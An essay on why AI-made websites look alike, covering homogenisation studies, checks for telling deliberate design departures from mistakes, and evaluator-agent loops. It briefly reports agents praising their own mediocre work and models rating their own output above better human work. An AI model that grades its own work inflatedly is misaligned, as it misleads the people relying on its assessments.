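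Websites were becoming more alike before anyone used AI to make them. In *The Default Is Not a Design Decision*, the designer hipuku (2026) cites a 2021 study of sixteen years of web pages, in which layouts grew more alike after 2007 and the average distance between sites fell by more than 30%. The researchers measured distance by counting the pixel-by-pixel edits needed to turn one site's colours or layout into another's, according to The Conversation's *Yes, websites really are starting to look more similar*. hipuku mainly blames platform guidelines and shared libraries of ready-made components. In 2024 the design company Figma withdrew an AI feature that kept producing near-copies of Apple's Weather app, and attributed the problem to design components it had commissioned for the feature.

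*We scanned 131 AI-built websites*, an exploratory audit, found common template features on 50.4% of AI-built sites and 50.0% of the comparison sites. Some designers believe they can recognise AI-made pages, and those quoted in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* look for signs such as the typeface Inter, a particular purple and coloured borders on the left of boxes. They may be recognising a style that people and AI tools both take from the same templates.

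### Good departures and mistakes

Sameness isn't always a fault. hipuku distinguishes functional consistency, which lets a newcomer recognise a button, from a uniform look that merely makes products hard to tell apart. A bus timetable that arranged the hours in an original way would make people miss their buses. A designer with taste can therefore follow convention, but must recognise when the usual answer is wrong for the brief. A system that can produce only the usual answer will fail in those cases.

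What is usual also varies by place. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AI models chose a minimalist layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour pages dense with information. The models' standard design was unusual for Japanese readers and a poor choice for them.

Kant saw the opposite danger, that nonsense can be original, so he also required works of genius to serve as models for others. Like Hume's test of time, this requirement takes years to apply. Automatic checks are quick, but they treat departures from their rules as errors. Under the guidelines behind *AUV-Bench*, most spacing should be in multiples of eight pixels and colours should be in proportions of roughly 60, 30 and 10%. A designer who breaks such a rule for emphasis fails the check just as a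 careless one does. *DesignTaste* instructed its judge to distinguish deliberate roughness from accidents, but gave it only one finished image to judge from.

More evidence would make the distinction easier. Suppose an AI system leaves the lower half of the festival poster blank. The committee could run four checks:

1. Ask what the convention was for. If people across the street can still read the name, date and place, the blank half has not cost the poster its purpose.
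2. Change the brief. If the system also leaves half of a timetable blank, the blank space is a habit and has nothing to do with the festival.
3. Restore the convention. Another designer fills the space sensibly, and a panel compares the two versions without knowing which came first. Correcting a mistake should improve the poster, while correcting a good departure should make it worse.
4. Ask again after a few weeks, since people may dislike something at first only because it is unfamiliar.

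None of these checks depends on what the system intended. That is an advantage, because a model's intentions are hard to establish and human designers also keep lucky accidents. The third check would make a good test for AI judges too, because a judge that always prefers the corrected version has learned the conventions but not when to break them.

### Turning judgement into better work

The simplest way to use a designer's judgement is to write it down as instructions. But instructions that steer a model away from one cliché can lead it into another. Those in *WebViSE* (2026), a project to improve AI-made websites, warn against replacing an unwanted black or neon palette with beige, cream or some other "safe" choice. If every page turns from purple to cream, the model is still not fitting its colours to the brief.

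Shin and colleagues propose that future tools have the model question the user's assumptions and offer alternatives before it finishes a page. They argue that people who build sites from loose descriptions are otherwise tempted to accept the first result. The proposal would help most if the alternatives really differed.

Anthropic described a more automatic method in a 2026 engineering account. One agent builds a web page, and a separate evaluator agent opens it, grades its design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and sends back criticism for the next version. Anthropic separated the roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. In one run, the first agent spent nine rounds on a fairly conventional museum website, then replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors explore room by room.

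That example shows that a system with an evaluator can move away from its default style, though not that the evaluator caused the change. It comes from an engineer's account of selected runs. The building agent had also received the grading criteria, and its pages were already better on the first attempt, before the evaluator had given any feedback. Some of the improvement therefore came from clearer instructions. A controlled test would have designers rank pages made with the criteria alone, with the criteria and extra rounds of revision, and with the evaluator's criticism as well.

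Separate agents may still have the same taste, especially if they run on the same model. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from Epoch's research, so the result may not carry over to design. A model that ranks its own work first can also be right, as GPT-6 Astra apparently was in the pixel-art test. But an evaluator biased towards its own kind of work will approve a page too early or send the designer back towards the generic style. Developers could check for this bias by adding excellent, unlabelled human-made pages to the loop. If the evaluator keeps scoring them below weaker AI pages, its criticism will probably make the work worse.

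A model can also produce better work without a better judge. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared short passages that trained creative writers and AI models wrote in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers judged the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writers' passages. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred its passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and a smaller one for quality. According to the researchers, the preference reversed because fine-tuning removed habits typical of AI prose, such as clichés.

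ChatGPT learned from books in which an author had already chosen good passages over bad ones, so it could reproduce the results of that author's taste without being trained to judge passages itself. This suggests that the generic style is a default that training can change, as Krea found with pictures. A design studio could train a model on its archive and might get pages that its clients prefer to the usual AI output.

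The experiment tested only imitation, though, and only in short passages. The 50 authors had developed their styles before any books in those styles existed to learn from. To test whether a model could do something similar, researchers would have to give it briefs that no existing style suits well, then judge its departures from those styles with checks like the ones for the half-blank poster.
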